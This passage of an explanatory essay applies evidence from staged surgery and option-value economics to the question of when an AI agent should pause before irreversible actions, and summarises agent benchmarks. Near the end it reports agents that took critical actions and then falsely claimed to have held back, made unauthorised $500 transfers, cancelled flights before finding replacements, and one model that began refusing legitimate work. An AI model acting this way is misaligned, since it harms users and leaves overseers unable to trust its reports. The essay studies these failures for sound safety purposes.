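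Both of those outcomes are open to bias, because patients and doctors knew who was still waiting for a second procedure. If a waiting patient complained of chest pain, a doctor might bring the procedure forward, and the trial would count it as unplanned. Bergmann, Jorda and colleagues (2026) raise this possibility in *Immediate versus staged revascularization in acute coronary syndrome and multivessel disease*. They add that the usual definition of a heart attack may overcount attacks around the time of a procedure, which could inflate the count more for staged patients because they have two procedures.

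Bergmann and colleagues pooled ten randomised trials with 5,651 patients, and nine of the ten excluded patients in cardiogenic shock. One year after treatment, 3.9 percent of the immediate group and 3.5 percent of the staged group had died. New heart attacks were less common with immediate treatment (2.7 percent against 4.0), but the confidence interval just included no difference. One of the largest trials in the pool, iMODERN, followed 1,146 patients for three years and found no significant difference in death, heart attack or admission for heart failure. Stable heart patients may have some extra heart attacks while they wait for the later stage of treatment, but the trials give no sign that staging increases their risk of death.

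### Infected hip replacements

When bacteria infect an artificial hip, the surgeon usually has to take it out, cut away infected tissue and fit a new one. Many surgeons do this in two operations. They leave a temporary spacer in place, treat the infection with antibiotics and fit the new hip weeks or months later. The patient is generally stable, and the surgeons wait mainly to make sure the infection has gone. This case is therefore a somewhat better model than a patient in shock for an AI agent unsure about a deletion.

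Blom, Lenguerrand and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical and cost effectiveness of single stage compared with two stage revision*, report the INFORM trial, which randomised 140 patients in the UK and Sweden. In the two-stage group, the median wait between operations was 3.7 months. The main outcome was a score from 0 to 100 for pain, stiffness and movement, where higher was better. At 18 months the groups differed by only 0.13 points, but at three months the single-stage group was 11.5 points ahead, since many patients in the two-stage group still had a spacer.

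Complications during surgery, mostly cracks and fractures in the bone, affected 8 percent of the single-stage group and 27 percent of the two-stage group, who faced this risk twice. Two-stage treatment also cost the British health and social care services about £10,000 more per patient. Clearing more infections might have justified the extra complications and expense, but signs of possible infection at 18 months were about equally common, at 14 percent after one operation and 11 percent after two. The trial was too small to rule out a worthwhile difference in infection, and Blom and colleagues say a trial designed around that outcome would have been unfeasibly large.

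A surgeon who can't be sure of having removed all the infected or dead tissue might still delay the new joint, according to a summary of the trial by NIHR, the British research funder. INFORM excluded patients whose surgeons considered them unsuitable for surgery, but otherwise it tested staging as a routine practice and found little benefit from the extra operation.

### Testing the pattern within one trial

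CULPRIT-SHOCK and the trials in stable patients fit the expected pattern, but the trials differed in more than the patients' condition. In CULPRIT-SHOCK, most patients in the staged group never had their other arteries treated, while in BIOVASC and MULTISTARS AMI, doctors planned a second procedure for everyone in the staged group. The waiting times and main outcomes also differed. A better test is to look for the pattern among patients in the same trial, treated by the same doctors under the same rules.

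OPTION-STEMI, a trial at 14 South Korean hospitals, comes closest. It randomised 994 patients who were not in shock, although a third had signs of heart failure on arrival. Cardiologists either treated all the arteries at once or treated the one causing the heart attack first and the others later in the same hospital stay, usually after about three days. The European Society of Cardiology (ESC) announced the overall result in 2025. Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026) analysed the patients with heart failure separately in *Complete revascularization timing in ST-segment elevation myocardial infarction and multivessel disease*. The figures below are the shares of patients who died, had another heart attack or needed an unplanned procedure within a year.

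| Patients | All arteries at once | Staged |
|---|---|---|
| With heart failure (329) | 22.8% | 13.3% |
| Without heart failure (665) | 8.0% | 9.5% |
| All (994) | 13.1% | 10.8% |

For patients with heart failure, immediate treatment raised the rate of these events by 79% (hazard ratio 1.79, confidence interval 1.05 to 3.04). For the others, it made no clear difference. A doctor who saw only the overall row would have little reason to treat the two groups differently. Youngkeun Ahn, who led the trial, concluded that doctors should limit immediate treatment to stable patients at low risk.

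The investigators planned this comparison in advance, which makes it more credible than a subgroup picked out afterwards, but it is still not conclusive. If heart failure made no difference to the effect of staging, chance would produce a contrast this strong in about one trial in 23, and trials commonly examine several subgroups. The short wait may also have helped the staged group, because the untreated arteries had only three days to cause another attack. Bergmann and colleagues found no relation between the length of the wait and the results across their ten trials, but ten trials could easily be too few to detect one.

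Some results don't fit this pattern. The German fracture trial gave no sign that staging helped very sick patients, and the Houston pilot trial found fewer deaths with staging even though it had excluded the least stable patients. Both trials were very small. Bergmann and colleagues also found that trials with older patients tended to favour immediate treatment more, which conflicts with the pattern if older patients are frailer, but they treat the finding only as a lead for future research.

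The claim that unstable patients benefit from a limited first procedure has good support in cardiogenic shock and moderate support in heart failure. In fractures, the evidence comes from only a few dozen patients. The claim that staging harms stable patients has weaker support. They lose time and comfort and undergo a second procedure with its own risks, but the trials have not shown lasting damage apart from some additional heart attacks. A doctor who is unsure whether a patient is stable therefore has some reason to prefer staging, at least where the wait is short and the patient is monitored.

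When an AI agent waits, it is usually to get information, as with the hip surgeons, so the finding about unstable patients seldom applies to it directly. Whether it should wait depends on how likely a check is to catch a mistake and how much harm the delay would do, and a decision rule can weigh these two factors explicitly.

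## Calculating whether to act now or in stages

Economists have studied a version of this problem since 1974, using land instead of databases. A planner can build on wild land now, or wait and decide later. Building is irreversible, and nobody yet knows how much the untouched land will be worth. Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis overstates the value of building now, because it replaces each uncertain future benefit with its average and so ignores what the planner could learn by waiting. Claude Henry published the same result that year.

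### What information is worth before an irreversible step

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the model in symbols. Let D be the future benefit of the land with buildings on it, and P the benefit without them. A planner who leaves the land alone, learns both values and then picks the better use can expect E[max(D, P)], where E means the average over everything that might happen. A planner who settles the later use today can expect only the better of the two averages. The difference is the option value of waiting:

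option value = E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

The option's value is never negative, because a planner can always ignore the new information. Suppose P is zero and D is equally likely to be a gain of $10 million or a loss of $6 million. A planner who has to decide today would build, for an average gain of $2 million. A planner who waits would build only if D turns out to be a gain, for an average gain of $5 million. The option is therefore worth $3 million, which is the 50 percent chance of a mistake multiplied by the $6 million it would cost.

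Building at once may still be right. If it would earn $4 million before the planner learned anything, waiting would cost more than it saved. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher never denied this. Fisher and Hanemann were replying to a critic who had confused the value of the information with the net advantage of waiting. Only the net advantage can be negative. The OECD lists uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn as the conditions for the information to have this value.

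The same reasoning applies to businesses. *The New Option View of Investment* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1995) explains where orthodox investment theory falls short, and *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives a worked example. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 now, but next year the price will change permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building now is worth $300 after costs. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386.

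The $86 advantage of waiting comes from two benefits minus lost revenue. Waiting lets the firm avoid an even chance of owning a loss-making factory, a benefit worth $114 today. It also postpones the $800 expense, saving $73, but gives up $100 of revenue. If the firm waited and then built whatever the price, it would make only $273, so waiting is better only because the firm acts on the price it learns. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build immediately, because the lost revenue would outweigh both benefits. An earlier paper, *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982), used simulations to show that the option to wait can have significant value under ordinary assumptions.

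### One rule for both reasons to wait

The planner and the firm wait only for information. Surgeons usually wait for the patient to get stronger, so a rule that covers both cases needs another term. Acting now has an expected cost of e0 × L + m0. Staging has an expected cost of e1 × L + m1, plus whatever it costs to hold. Staging is therefore better when

**(e0 − e1)L + (m0 − m1) > k + cT + fF**

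| Symbol | Meaning | Bleeding patient | Order database |
|---|---|---|---|
| e0, e1 | Chance that the final action is wrong, now and later | Surgeon keeps bowel that is dying | Agent deletes genuine orders |
| L | Loss if it is wrong | Infection, perhaps death | Lost sales, refunds, angry customers |
| m0, m1 | Expected harm from acting on a strained system, now and later | Death from shock and failed clotting | A large repair crashes a busy server |
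| k | Fixed cost of holding | A second operation | Copying the data, calling in a reviewer |
| c, T | Hourly cost of holding, and hours held | Intensive care, risk of infection | Orders the shop cannot take |
| f, F | Chance that the temporary measure fails, and the loss if it does | Packs fail to stop the bleeding | The copy turns out to be unusable |

Every term has to be in the same unit, such as dollars or deaths per hundred patients. The left side is what waiting gains and the right side is what it loses.

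For the man with gunshot wounds, e0 and e1 were almost equal, and nearly all the gain was in m. The heart trials suggest that the right choice depends on how stable the patient is, and m accounts for this too. A second look at doubtful bowel belongs under e.

An agent's gain also usually comes from e, because m0 and m1 cancel out unless the system is under strain. The m terms can also count against waiting. If an infection is spreading, the patient may be weaker tomorrow, which would make m1 larger than m0.

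### The order database in dollars

Suppose the agent repairing the online shop's database is ready to delete the rows it considers duplicates. The figures are invented. There is a 10 percent chance that the agent has misidentified the rows, and deleting genuine orders would cost $1,000,000. If it pauses writes for four hours while staff check the doubtful rows, the chance of error falls to 2 percent. Setting up the pause and the check costs $5,000, and the shop loses $10,000 in orders each hour that writes are paused. The other terms are zero.

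- Gain from staging: (0.10 − 0.02) × $1,000,000 = $80,000
- Cost of staging: $5,000 + 4 × $10,000 = $45,000

The agent should stage the repair, which leaves the shop $35,000 better off on average. The two plans break even if the wait for someone to check the rows is 7.5 hours. If the only person who can recognise a genuine repeat order starts work in nine hours, the agent should delete the rows now or find another way to check them.

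Now suppose the agent is more reliable and e0 is 4 percent. Staging gains only $20,000 and still costs $45,000, so acting now is better by $25,000. If the server is also so busy that an immediate repair would do an expected $25,000 more damage than a repair in four hours, m0 − m1 adds $25,000 to the gain from staging. The two plans are then equal, though neither gain alone would cover the cost of the pause.

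Once the pause has begun, only the remaining cost matters, because money already spent can't be recovered. Suppose that after four hours the staff have learned nothing and say they need five more. A nine-hour hold would have been a mistake at the outset, since it would have cost $95,000 for a gain of $80,000. But the remaining five hours cost only $50,000 and the gain is still available, so the agent should keep waiting. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) finds a similar asymmetry for an agent that can search for an answer itself or pay to ask a person. The agent can avoid the fee until it submits a question but can't recover it afterwards, so it should use one limit on failed searches before asking and another after. When the fee is small, it should ask at once and keep searching while it waits.

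### When a check cannot change the decision

The rule compares two ways of carrying out the same action but omits the option of abandoning it, which matters when the stakes are very high. Under the rule, a larger L always makes checking more attractive. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), a mathematical treatment of agents that rely on stored information, shows that this is true only up to a point if the agent can abandon the action.

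Suppose an agent has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, can run a check that is right 90 percent of the time, and would lose $20,000 by giving up. A favourable result lowers the chance of error to about 1.2 percent, and an unfavourable one raises it to 50 percent. If a mistake would cost less than $40,000, the agent should go ahead even after an unfavourable result. If it would cost more than about $1.64 million, the agent should give up even after a favourable one. The check can be worth paying for only when the cost of a mistake falls between those two amounts, and a more reliable check would widen the range.

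*CATWAY* (2026) includes this third choice in a rule for robots, which can carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse. Under its assumed penalties, carrying out an otherwise clear instruction stops being the best choice once the chance that it is unsafe reaches 1 in 19. The threshold is low because the penalty for carrying out an unsafe instruction is 18 units higher than for asking about it, while the penalty for an unnecessary question is only one unit.

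### Delay can be irreversible too

Environmental economists noticed early on that precautions can be hard to reverse. A power company that installs pollution controls cannot recover the money if the pollution turns out to be harmless, but if it waits, the pollution may permanently damage a lake. Pommeret and Prieur describe these two irreversibilities in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*. The unrecoverable spending favours a later or weaker policy, while the permanent damage favours an earlier or stronger one, so knowing that a step is irreversible is not enough to decide whether to take it.

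The term cT is also accurate only if every hour of delay costs the same, and in practice the cost often jumps at a deadline. Pindyck mentions a patent about to expire and a competitor about to enter a market with room for only one firm. In the shop, the third hour of a pause may cost $10,000 and the fourth $200,000 if the warehouse's last delivery van leaves at the end of the third. An agent facing a deadline like that should replace cT with the total cost of waiting until a particular time.

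*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) applies this kind of calculation to the much larger decision of when to launch AI far more capable than people. Bostrom compares this to a heart patient's decision about whether to have a risky operation. Waiting gives safety research time to reduce the chance of catastrophe, but about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes that such an AI might prevent. In Bostrom's model, launching earlier is better if safety progress is very fast, because the danger is soon removed, or very slow, because there is little reason to wait. The longest delays are best when progress is between intermediate and slow.

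The model counts only the interests of people alive now. Including future generations could justify much longer delays, and Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, strongly rejects the model's case for moving quickly. Bostrom finds that when tests can reveal how risky the system is, the best policy is to launch early if they go well and late if they don't, instead of on a fixed date. This narrower result also applies to ordinary agents. For the shop, it means ending the pause when the check is finished, even if that takes one hour instead of four.

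### Choosing how much to commit

Epstein's *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980) proves that for an all-or-nothing irreversible choice, such as deleting the rows or leaving them, expecting better information never weakens the case for waiting. The effect is uncertain when people choose how much to commit. Critics of the option argument often cite the paper for the claim that expecting better information doesn't always favour the flexible choice, but the result supports that claim only when the size of the commitment can vary.

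One of his examples is a planner who decides how much farmland to turn into highway. If better information is coming, the planner should pave less now. Another is a person dividing savings over three periods, who will learn something about the return on investment before the second decision. Spending is irreversible, so better information is a reason to keep more money back. But it also lets the saver invest more wisely later, which is a reason to spend more now. Which effect is stronger depends on the saver's relative risk aversion, a measure of how quickly extra money loses its value as a person gets richer. The saver keeps more back if it is below 1 and spends more if it is above 1.

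Later work has not removed the ambiguity. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied a product that may turn out to be toxic. In their model, expected scientific progress justifies using less of it now only if people's prudence, roughly their urge to set more aside when the future is uncertain, is more than twice their aversion to risk. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues in response that the preference for flexibility holds more widely than economists had recognised, though not when people are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods. For an agent, these results bear mainly on how large the first step should be, and they give it little reason to rush an all-or-nothing deletion.

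A more practical difficulty is that sometimes the only way to get the information is to act. In Fisher and Hanemann's example, a company may have to drill exploratory wells off the California coast to learn whether the oil there is worth extracting. Waiting then leaves e1 equal to e0, and the sensible first stage is a small amount of the action. An agent might similarly delete ten rows to see whether another program depends on them. Fisher and Hanemann think such cases are unusual in conservation, because biologists can study a forest without anybody cutting it down. Agents may often be able to learn without acting too, since they can try the deletion on a copy.

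### How wrong can the estimates be?

The most serious objection to the rule is that somebody has to supply the numbers. In the database case, staging costs $45,000 no matter how likely the agent is to be wrong, but the gain depends heavily on e0. The table varies e0 while keeping e1 at 2 percent and the other figures unchanged.

| True e0 | Gain from staging | Net result of staging |
|---|---|---|
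| 2% | $0 | −$45,000 |
| 4% | $20,000 | −$25,000 |
| 6.5% | $45,000 | $0 |
| 10% | $80,000 | +$35,000 |
| 20% | $180,000 | +$135,000 |

Each percentage point in the chance of error, e0, is worth $10,000, the same as an hour of lost orders. An agent that estimates e0 at 4 percent when it is really 10 will delete the rows at once and cost the shop an average of $35,000. Estimating 10 percent when the truth is 4 costs $25,000. Large underestimates can cost much more than large overestimates. Overestimating e0 can waste at most the $45,000 cost of the hold, provided the check finishes on time, but an agent that believes 4 percent when the truth is 20 costs the shop an average of $135,000.

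This is a reason to take unlikely but bad possibilities seriously. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that e0 is 4 percent and a 20 percent chance that it is 20 percent. Acting now would be better if e0 were 4 percent, but the average is 7.2 percent, which is above the break-even point, so the agent should stage. The break-even point also depends on how much the check is assumed to reduce risk. If the check catches four out of five mistakes, instead of always leaving a 2 percent risk, staging is better once e0 exceeds about 5.6 percent.

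Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, show how to use measurements to set the values in such a rule. Their simulated robot has failed to pick something up, and it can act on its own diagnosis or first ask a person. A wrong repair carries a penalty 10 units larger than a correct one, and asking a question carries a penalty of 3. The person answers correctly 80 percent of the time, unhelpfully 15 percent and wrongly 5 percent. If the robot's diagnosis is right 40 percent of the time, asking cuts its chance of error from 60 percent to 14 percent. This lowers the expected repair penalty by 4.6 units, more than the 3 units for asking, so the robot should ask. If its diagnosis is right 80 percent of the time, asking lowers the expected repair penalty by only 1.2 units, so the robot should act without asking.

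The break-even accuracy is about 59 percent at that penalty per question. It rises to 82 percent if the penalty is 1 unit, and at 10 units the robot should never ask. Pathak and Krishna conclude that e0 should come from measured accuracy, because the stated confidence of the six fairly small models they tested did not indicate whether a diagnosis was correct.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested a related calculation with users in *When Should Users Check?*. They modelled how long people take to check an agent's work, find a mistake, correct it and redo the later steps, and used the model to decide when the agent should stop for confirmation. In a study of 48 people, stopping at those points cut task completion time by 13.54 percent compared with checking only at the end, and 39 people preferred it. But the model counts only time, and users could redo whatever went wrong, so the result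 supports calculating when to check but does not test the rule on irreversible losses.

An operator can estimate e0 by running the agent on past repairs whose correct answers are known, but small tests give imprecise estimates. Four mistakes in 100 runs would be compatible with a true error rate from about 1 to 10 percent, and either acting now or staging could be the better choice within that range. Forty mistakes in 1,000 runs would narrow the range to roughly 3 to 5 percent, enough to favour acting now at the shop's prices, as long as the next repair resembles the ones in the test.

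## Choosing the signs that should trigger staging

An operator has time to estimate an agent's error rate, but a surgeon with a bleeding patient has no time to work through a formula. Surgeons rely on triggers, which are signs, fixed in advance, that call for staging instead of acting in one step. For example, if it is already known that patients below a certain temperature tend to do better with a short operation, the surgeon only has to check the patient's temperature.

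### What surgeons watch for

Asensio and colleagues gave surgeons at an American hospital a guideline that suggested damage control for any patient with one of 12 findings, and reported the results in 2004. Yu and colleagues (2009) used a similar list in China, and Rice and colleagues (2012) studied a shorter one at 100 hospitals in 26 countries. Roberts and colleagues set out all three in their review of the evidence for damage control. The main entries are:

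| Sign | Asensio | Yu | Rice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body temperature | 34 °C or below | Below 35 °C | Below 35 °C |
| Arterial pH | 7.2 or below | Below 7.25 | Below 7.3 |
| Red cells given | More than 4 litres | More than 10 units | – |
| Other blood chemistry | Bicarbonate 15 mEq/L or below | – | Lactate above 4 mmol/L |
| Clotting | Failure during the operation | Slow results on standard tests | – |
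| Blood pressure | – | Systolic below 70 | – |
| The operation itself | Major vessel injury, or a liver wound that needs packing | Abdomen too swollen to close, or more than 90 minutes of surgery expected | – |

A unit of red cells is roughly 300 millilitres, so 4 litres is about 13 units. Low bicarbonate and high lactate are also signs that acid is building up.

The lists largely agree on what to measure but use different thresholds. A patient at 34.5 °C with a pH of 7.25 meets both the temperature and pH criteria on Rice's list, one of them on Yu's and neither on Asensio's. The differences between the pH thresholds are larger than they look because pH is logarithmic, and blood at 7.2 has a hydrogen ion concentration about a quarter higher than blood at 7.3.

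### Why surgeons should act early

A patient who reaches these values is already in serious trouble. *Management of bleeding and coagulopathy following major trauma*, an older edition of the European bleeding guideline (Spahn, Bouillon and colleagues, 2013), estimates that clotting factors lose about 10 percent of their function for each degree the body cools, or roughly 30 percent at 34 °C. Standard clotting tests can miss this loss because laboratories warm the blood sample to 37 °C first. A surgeon who waits for an abnormal result may therefore not get one, even when the cold has impaired the patient's clotting.

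The signs also compound one another. Cosgriff and colleagues studied 58 injured patients, and Roberts and colleagues report the study's estimates for people who needed more than ten units of red cells in a day. The chance of serious clotting failure was 10 percent with severe injuries alone. It was 39 percent if systolic blood pressure had also fallen below 70, 85 percent if the patient had cooled below 34 °C as well, and 98 percent if all these signs were present along with a pH below 7.1.

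Staging may not help much once several warning signs have appeared. Sharp and Locicero (1992) counted how many of five warning signs were present in each of 39 patients whom surgeons had already packed to control bleeding. Survival was 82 percent among patients with no more than one sign, 17 percent among those with two or three, and zero among those with four or five. Patients with more signs were sicker to begin with, so these figures don't prove that earlier packing would have saved them. But they do suggest that a surgeon who waits for several signs to be sure will stage mostly for patients who die anyway. Roberts and colleagues likewise suspect that some patients have deteriorated too far for damage control to improve survival.

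Some signs are available sooner, such as the rate of transfusion. A patient can receive three units of red cells within an hour long before the total reaches ten units, and Savage and colleagues found that surgeons were more likely to stage once a patient had passed that rate. Hirshberg and colleagues built a model from the path of the bullet and the lowest blood pressure in the emergency department, both known before the first incision. The model identified 83 percent of the patients whom surgeons went on to stage and wrongly flagged 7 percent of the others. However, it predicted what surgeons would do, which may not be what was best for the patient.

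Roberts and colleagues argue that the direction of change probably matters more than any single value. Surveyed surgeons thought a full repair was probably safe unless the abnormality persisted during the operation. On this view, a patient at 35.5 °C and falling may need a short operation more than one at 34.5 °C and warming. Reading a trend takes at least two measurements, but these can be minutes apart.

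### How well the signs hold up

The review by Roberts and colleagues covers 39 studies, of which 36 followed patients and three surveyed surgeons. Between them the studies proposed 59 distinct reasons to stage. The reviewers asked four questions about each:

| Question | Technical name | Reasons with supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Do surgeons stage when they see this sign? | Content validity | 10 |
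| Do patients with the sign do badly after definitive surgery? | Construct validity | 9 |
| Do patients with the sign do better if surgeons stage? | Criterion validity | 6 |
| Do surgeons given the same case make the same decision? | Reliability | None (no studies) |

Only criterion validity is direct evidence about whether to stage. A sign can have content validity because surgeons routinely act on it, even if they are wrong to. A sign with construct validity identifies patients in danger, but a patient who would die after a long operation might also die after a short one. For example, a pH below 7.2 before surgery was associated with lower survival even among patients who had damage control surgery.

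The six reasons with criterion validity include cold, acidic blood, clotting failure during the operation and certain combinations of injuries. The evidence for them, which includes Stone's comparison and the Pennsylvania subgroup, is thin, and confounding by indication affects all of it. The review is also inconsistent about gunshot wounds to both the pancreas and a major abdominal vessel. According to its text, survival improved greatly with staging, but the odds ratio for survival in its table is 0.08, which would mean that far fewer staged patients lived.

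Asensio's guideline made no visible difference to survival, with an odds ratio of 0.99 between the 53 patients treated after its introduction and the 86 treated before. The later patients spent fewer days in intensive care (14 on average, down from 22) and had fewer abscesses. All 139 patients had damage control operations, so the comparison shows at most that surgeons staged better with the guideline than without it. Other care may have improved over the same years.

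Rice's study is more encouraging. Patients whose doctors departed substantially from the protocol had half the odds of being alive at 90 days, after adjustment for 13 other factors. But the doctors may have departed from it because something was already going wrong.

In a 2004 Canadian survey, surgeons' decisions depended on more than the patient's readings. The survey described two patients who both had a temperature of 34 °C, a pH of 7.16 and markedly slow clotting, and who both met Asensio's criteria. The first had no injuries other than a torn spleen, which the surgeon had removed. Only 9 percent of surgeons would have left this patient's abdomen open if it would close easily. The second had a ruptured liver, a damaged bowel, low blood pressure and blood oozing from every cut surface, and 75 percent would have left the abdomen open. The surgeons presumably reasoned that the first patient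 would recover because the source of the bleeding was gone.

### The same operation in different hospitals

If surgeons interpret the signs differently, similar patients will get different operations at different hospitals. *Variation in use of damage control laparotomy for trauma by trauma centers* (Roberts, Faris and colleagues, 2021) covers 12 leading American trauma centres in 2012 and 2013. The share of patients needing urgent abdominal surgery who had damage control ranged from 33 to 83 percent, but mortality did not differ significantly between the centres.

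Part of that spread is chance. The figures come from 329 patients, about 27 per centre, and surgeons staged 65 percent of them overall. If every centre had followed the same policy on equal numbers of similar patients, the rates would typically still have ranged from about 50 to 80 percent. Chance could therefore explain the highest rate, but a rate of 33 percent is hard to explain without some difference in patients or practice.

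In 2014, Roberts, Faris and their co-authors also surveyed 199 trauma centres in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Of the 31 busiest top-level centres, 15 reported using damage control at least once a week and two reported never using it. After adjustment for the number and type of injuries each centre saw, the odds of using it more than once a month were still about seven times as high at American centres as at Canadian ones, although the confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 40. These figures are based on directors' estimates rather than counts from records.

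In another part of the same survey, surgeons gave fairly consistent answers about when damage control was appropriate, so they seem to agree more about written cases than their hospitals do in practice. The hospitals may see different patients, or surgeons may read the same signs differently when they are tired, alone at night or short of blood for transfusion. We can't tell without a study of reliability.

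### Signs an AI agent could use

Instead of a patient's temperature, an agent can measure the state of the systems it works on. The table below lists five proposed triggers for staging when an agent is about to take an irreversible step. They are inferences from the surgical lists and from mistakes that agents make, not validated thresholds.

| Sign | How software could measure it | In the order database |
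|---|---|---|
| Conflicting records | Two sources that ought to match give different values for something the action depends on | The database shows 4,000 duplicates and the payment company's records show 3,100 |
| Failed tool | A tool needed to check the action returns an error, and no other tool can do the same check | The search that separates repeat orders from duplicates keeps timing out |
| Changing state | The same query gives different answers moments apart, though the agent has changed nothing | New garbled rows appear between two counts |
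| Missing authority | No approval on record names this action and its scope | The overseer approved "tidying up", not deleting 4,000 rows |
| No tested way back | Nobody has successfully restored the system from the current backup | A copy exists, but no one has tried to load it |

As in surgery, these signs are most useful before the damage occurs. Software should check them before the first irreversible call, and recheck those that can change just before the call executes.

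A sign is useful only if it appears much more often when something is wrong than when nothing is. By the shop's figures from the decision rule, if 4 percent of repairs would go wrong, staging every repair loses an average of $25,000 per repair. Suppose the two counts of duplicates disagree in 80 percent of the repairs that would go wrong and in 20 percent of the rest. When they disagree, the chance of error is about 14 percent and staging is worth about $78,000. When they agree, the chance is about 1 percent and the agent should go ahead without staging. Staging only after a disagreement therefore saves the shop about $17,000 per repair, averaged over all repairs.

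Now suppose the counts also disagree in 60 percent of sound repairs, perhaps because the payment company updates its records slowly. They still disagree in 80 percent of bad repairs, but a disagreement now implies only a 5 percent chance of error. This is below the break-even point of 6.5 percent, so the shop should stop using disagreement as a trigger. An operator can estimate how often the counts disagree in sound and bad repairs from logs of past repairs, which is much easier than running the equivalent study on patients.

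### Whether agents notice for themselves

A capable agent might not need a list of signs. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated software environments. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, so that the agent should go ahead with one but refuse or ask about the other. The reason might be a missing fact, a broken tool or conflicting information, such as a meeting that the user says is at two but the calendar lists at three. An agent scores only if it handles both versions correctly, so always acting or always refusing earns zero.

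The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both halves right in 59.5 percent of pairs, followed closely by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4 percent. GPT-4o came last at 33 percent. On average, the models went ahead in 81 percent of the tasks where they should have, but held back in only 59 percent of those where they should have held back.

Three of the benchmark's categories resemble triggers in the table above. On average, models got both halves right in 28 percent of pairs with conflicting evidence, the worst result in any category. The average was about 36 percent where an action had serious consequences and the user had given no sign of considering them. It was about 56 percent where an essential tool failed. Liu and colleagues could not test a changing state, because nothing in their environments changed unless the agent changed it.

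Models correctly held back about as often whether or not the action was permanent. They did so in 58.5 percent of tasks that would have altered data or sent something, and in 61.8 percent of tasks that only called for a report. Ideally the first rate would be higher, since a wrong deletion is much harder to correct than a wrong report.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to hold back is largely independent of its ability to do tasks. When a model correctly went ahead on one version in a pair, it was, if anything, slightly less likely to hold back correctly on the other (average correlation −0.10). Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro went ahead correctly about equally often, but Pro, the larger model, held back correctly 21 percentage points more often.

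The finding is narrow because the test of "acting" checks only whether the agent took the required steps, not whether it did the job well. A model that is eager to act will also do well on one version in each pair and badly on the other, whatever its abilities. When Liu and colleagues separated eagerness from the ability to tell the two versions apart, the strongest models in the Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 families were better at this than the weaker or older ones. DeepSeek's newer model was not better, and had mostly become more eager. So better models may well notice more, but an operator can't assume this from their scores on ordinary tasks.

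The newest models Liu and colleagues tested were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 came later, so the scores may understate what agents can do now.

### Cancelling the flight first

One failure in the benchmark is almost exactly what staging should prevent. A user asks a travel agent to cancel an outbound flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. The agent cancels the flight before looking for a replacement, finds nothing suitable and reports that the rebooking failed, leaving the user with no flight.

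The user had requested every step, and the agent reported the result honestly, but it did the steps in the wrong order. It should have searched for seats before cancelling, because searching changes nothing and a cancellation may be impossible to undo. In one version of the task, the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, so the problem was visible in the request before the agent acted. Seven models still cancelled before pointing it out.

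In 2.6 percent of the runs where they should have stopped, agents took a critical action and then claimed to have held back. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did this in about a tenth of the runs where the task involved changing something. They also made unauthorised $500 transfers after acknowledging that the tool for verifying them was missing.

Liu and colleagues looked separately at tasks where the problem appeared only once the agent had started work. In 74 percent of the failures, a tool had already returned evidence of the problem, but the agent carried on. In another 23 percent, the agent never came across the evidence, and in the remaining 3 percent it acted before the evidence could have appeared. The agent may not have understood the evidence it received, but a simple program comparing two fields would have had the same information and could have stopped the agent.

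### Telling the agent or checking its calls

The easiest way to give an agent a list of triggers is to write it into the instructions. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding a short paragraph instructing the model to check for ambiguity, contradictions and missing tools, and to stop if it found any. Gemini 3 Flash's score rose from 40 to 63 percent of pairs, higher than any model's score in the main test. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 37 to 58 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 was already cautious, and its score fell from 59 to 51 percent because it began refusing work it should have done. Liu and colleagues wrote the paragraph knowing what the benchmark contained, so an operator who has to guess at the dangers would probably gain less.

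The alternative is to check each call outside the model. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian define three gaps that should stop an agent. It may lack a necessary detail, as when a user asks for a bonus for Sarah and the company employs two Sarahs. It may be unable to confirm the state of the system. Or it may lack explicit approval for a binding step. They built a runtime checkpoint, which is software that looks for these gaps each time the agent tries to use a tool. (How such gates work in detail is a separate matter from which signs they should look for.)

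They tried it on 144 simulated requests in personnel management and server administration. In 120 something was missing, and in the other 24 the user had given clear approval. Each cell below gives the percentage of hazardous requests blocked, followed by the percentage of approved requests completed, for four of the seven models:

| Model | No safety instructions | Written instructions | Runtime checkpoint |
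|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53 / 79 | 83 / 4 | 90 / 92 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62 / 29 | 76 / 8 | 90 / 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80 / 46 | 82 / 63 | 91 / 92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51 / 92 | 63 / 83 | 88 / 75 |

With written instructions, GPT-4o kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given, and completed only one of 24 approved requests. With the checkpoint, all seven models blocked between 87.5 and 91 percent of hazardous requests and completed at least 75 percent of approved ones. Llama, the most compliant of the seven without safeguards, completed fewer approved requests with the checkpoint.

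The size of the improvement is uncertain. The models without safety instructions were told to work efficiently and not to delay, which probably made them more reckless than usual. The checkpoint condition also told the agent not to ask again once the user had approved, which may explain much of the recovery in completed requests. The 144 requests are variations on 24 originals, so the 24 approved ones may cover as few as four different situations.

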